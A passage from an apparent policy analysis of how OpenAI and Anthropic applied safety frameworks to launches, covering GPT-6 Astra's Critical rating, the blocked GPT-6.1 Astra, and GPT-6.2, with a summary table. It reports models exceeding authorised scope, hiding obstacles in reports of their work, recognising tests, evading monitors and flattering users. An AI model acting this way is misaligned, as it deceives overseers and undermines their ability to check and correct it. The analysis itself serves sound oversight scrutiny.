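Before the largest run restarted, the public had a list of controls and a fairly detailed monitoring procedure. It didn't have the kind of Critical standard the framework seems to intend, which would state a level of protection that someone could compare with the safeguards in place. The fullest explanation of what Critical capabilities require appeared four days after the restart. The test for release was still whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the phrase the framework already used for High.

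OpenAI can defend its conduct by pointing to the wording of the rule. The rule requires it to specify the safeguards but not to publish them, and it may well have specified them internally. In August OpenAI had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and a strict reader could argue that the duty to halt began on 1 September, by which time OpenAI believed its safeguards were good enough.

That defence changes the meaning of "halt". OpenAI has treated doubt about a threshold as grounds for acting as if the model had crossed it, but here the doubt led to stricter controls and a partial pause instead of the halt that the text prescribes. Letting any compliant work continue is a different rule. It may be a better one, because engineers need to run the model to test its safeguards, but OpenAI should have written it down before needing it.

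OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework as expected when it announced the Critical rating. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 edition. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 doesn't count as the promised revision, because OpenAI kept the older document as the foundation.

OpenAI had apparently still not published the rewritten framework by December. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, explains the company's safeguards and practice but isn't a new edition of the framework. In the meantime, OpenAI had released three more Critical models under the old version.

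The written threshold led OpenAI to investigate more closely, inform the public and strengthen its controls, which it might not have done otherwise. But the framework set no standard for Critical safeguards, so the company had to decide for itself, in under four weeks, what would be enough.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

In late September, OpenAI held back the next version of its flagship model. No published rule set a threshold for the behaviour that led to this decision. The closest was OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to block launches over deception and unreliability. The Preparedness Framework also lists arguments the company can use to show that a model won't cause severe harm by itself, for instance that it consistently follows instructions or has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception. As with the safeguards, the framework sets no numerical threshold for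 "sufficiently".

OpenAI said it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An agent with these faults might change other files when asked to fix one, or report a finished job without mentioning a test it had skipped. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a *New York Times* report that the model didn't meet OpenAI's safety standards. OpenAI apparently gave no test score or threshold that the model had missed.

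It isn't publicly clear who made the decision. Under the framework, it belonged to the chief executive or his delegate, but it is unknown whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the block or the company's leaders acted first.

OpenAI blocked only the larger model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and put GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper version for everyday work, on sale. It described Astra as "held back", which suggests a temporary hold, but it seems to have published no conditions for releasing it. Astra had still not been released by December, and the hold has in effect become a cancellation because a successor has taken its place.

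That successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November together with GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days from its stock market debut, so both had reasons to want a strong new product on sale. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", roughly a model's habit of hiding an obstacle that prevented it from doing its work.

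According to the card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading the monitors in some of them. thezvi argues that similar scores mean the company is losing ground, because the challenge gets harder and tests become more misleading as models improve.

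OpenAI blocked GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model described its own work, then released GPT-6.2, which did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a measure of the same thing. The two decisions could be consistent, since GPT-6.1 Astra may have done far worse. But without GPT-6.1 Astra's score or the limit it failed, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.2 passed the same test or OpenAI relaxed it.

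The constraints on GPT-6.2 mostly concern cyberattacks. On an internal test of recent Chrome and V8 flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra got a computer to run an attacker's code in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The cheaper Sol succeeded in 50.5 percent. In tests by the security firm Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

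OpenAI responded with stricter default limits on risky cyber requests. It admits that these limits hinder some legitimate research and make the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. It also adjusted what the models refuse after early tests showed they were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports only that the company is investigating the cause of the omitted obstacles.

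GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first public model at the High level for AI self-improvement. That level requires only protection against theft, so the rating didn't by itself restrict the launch.

OpenAI blocked the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on a judgement made for that case. The decision was probably the most expensive of the five, because the company gave up a finished flagship model in the middle of a commercial race. It shows that OpenAI will sometimes block a launch because a model behaves badly, without waiting for a disaster, but it didn't set a score that the next product team has to reach.

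### The five cases side by side

| Model | Written rule | Evidence | Decision | Constraints | What followed | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Models shouldn't flatter users, but no launch test checked | Good metrics; uneasy testers | Release | None | Withdrawal within days; behaviour problems can now block a launch | Fresh judgement |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Treat a model as past the threshold unless Anthropic can show otherwise | Weapons threshold not ruled out | Release with stronger safeguards | Filters on weapons questions; tighter security | Same protections on later models | The rule, edited eight days before |
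| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None that required a restriction | Thousands of serious software flaws found | Limited release | Selected organisations, for defensive work | One model offered as Fable and Mythos with different safeguards | Fresh judgement, stricter than the rule |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | Critical not ruled out, then confirmed; 91.5% of jailbreaks refused | Partial pause, then release | Advanced cyber use for testers only; monitoring of tool use | Vetted customers got GPT-6 Cyber; no rewritten framework by December | The rule prompted action; judgement set what was enough |
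| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No published pass mark | Exceeded its authorised scope; poor reporting of its own work | Block | Not applicable | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it in November | Fresh judgement |
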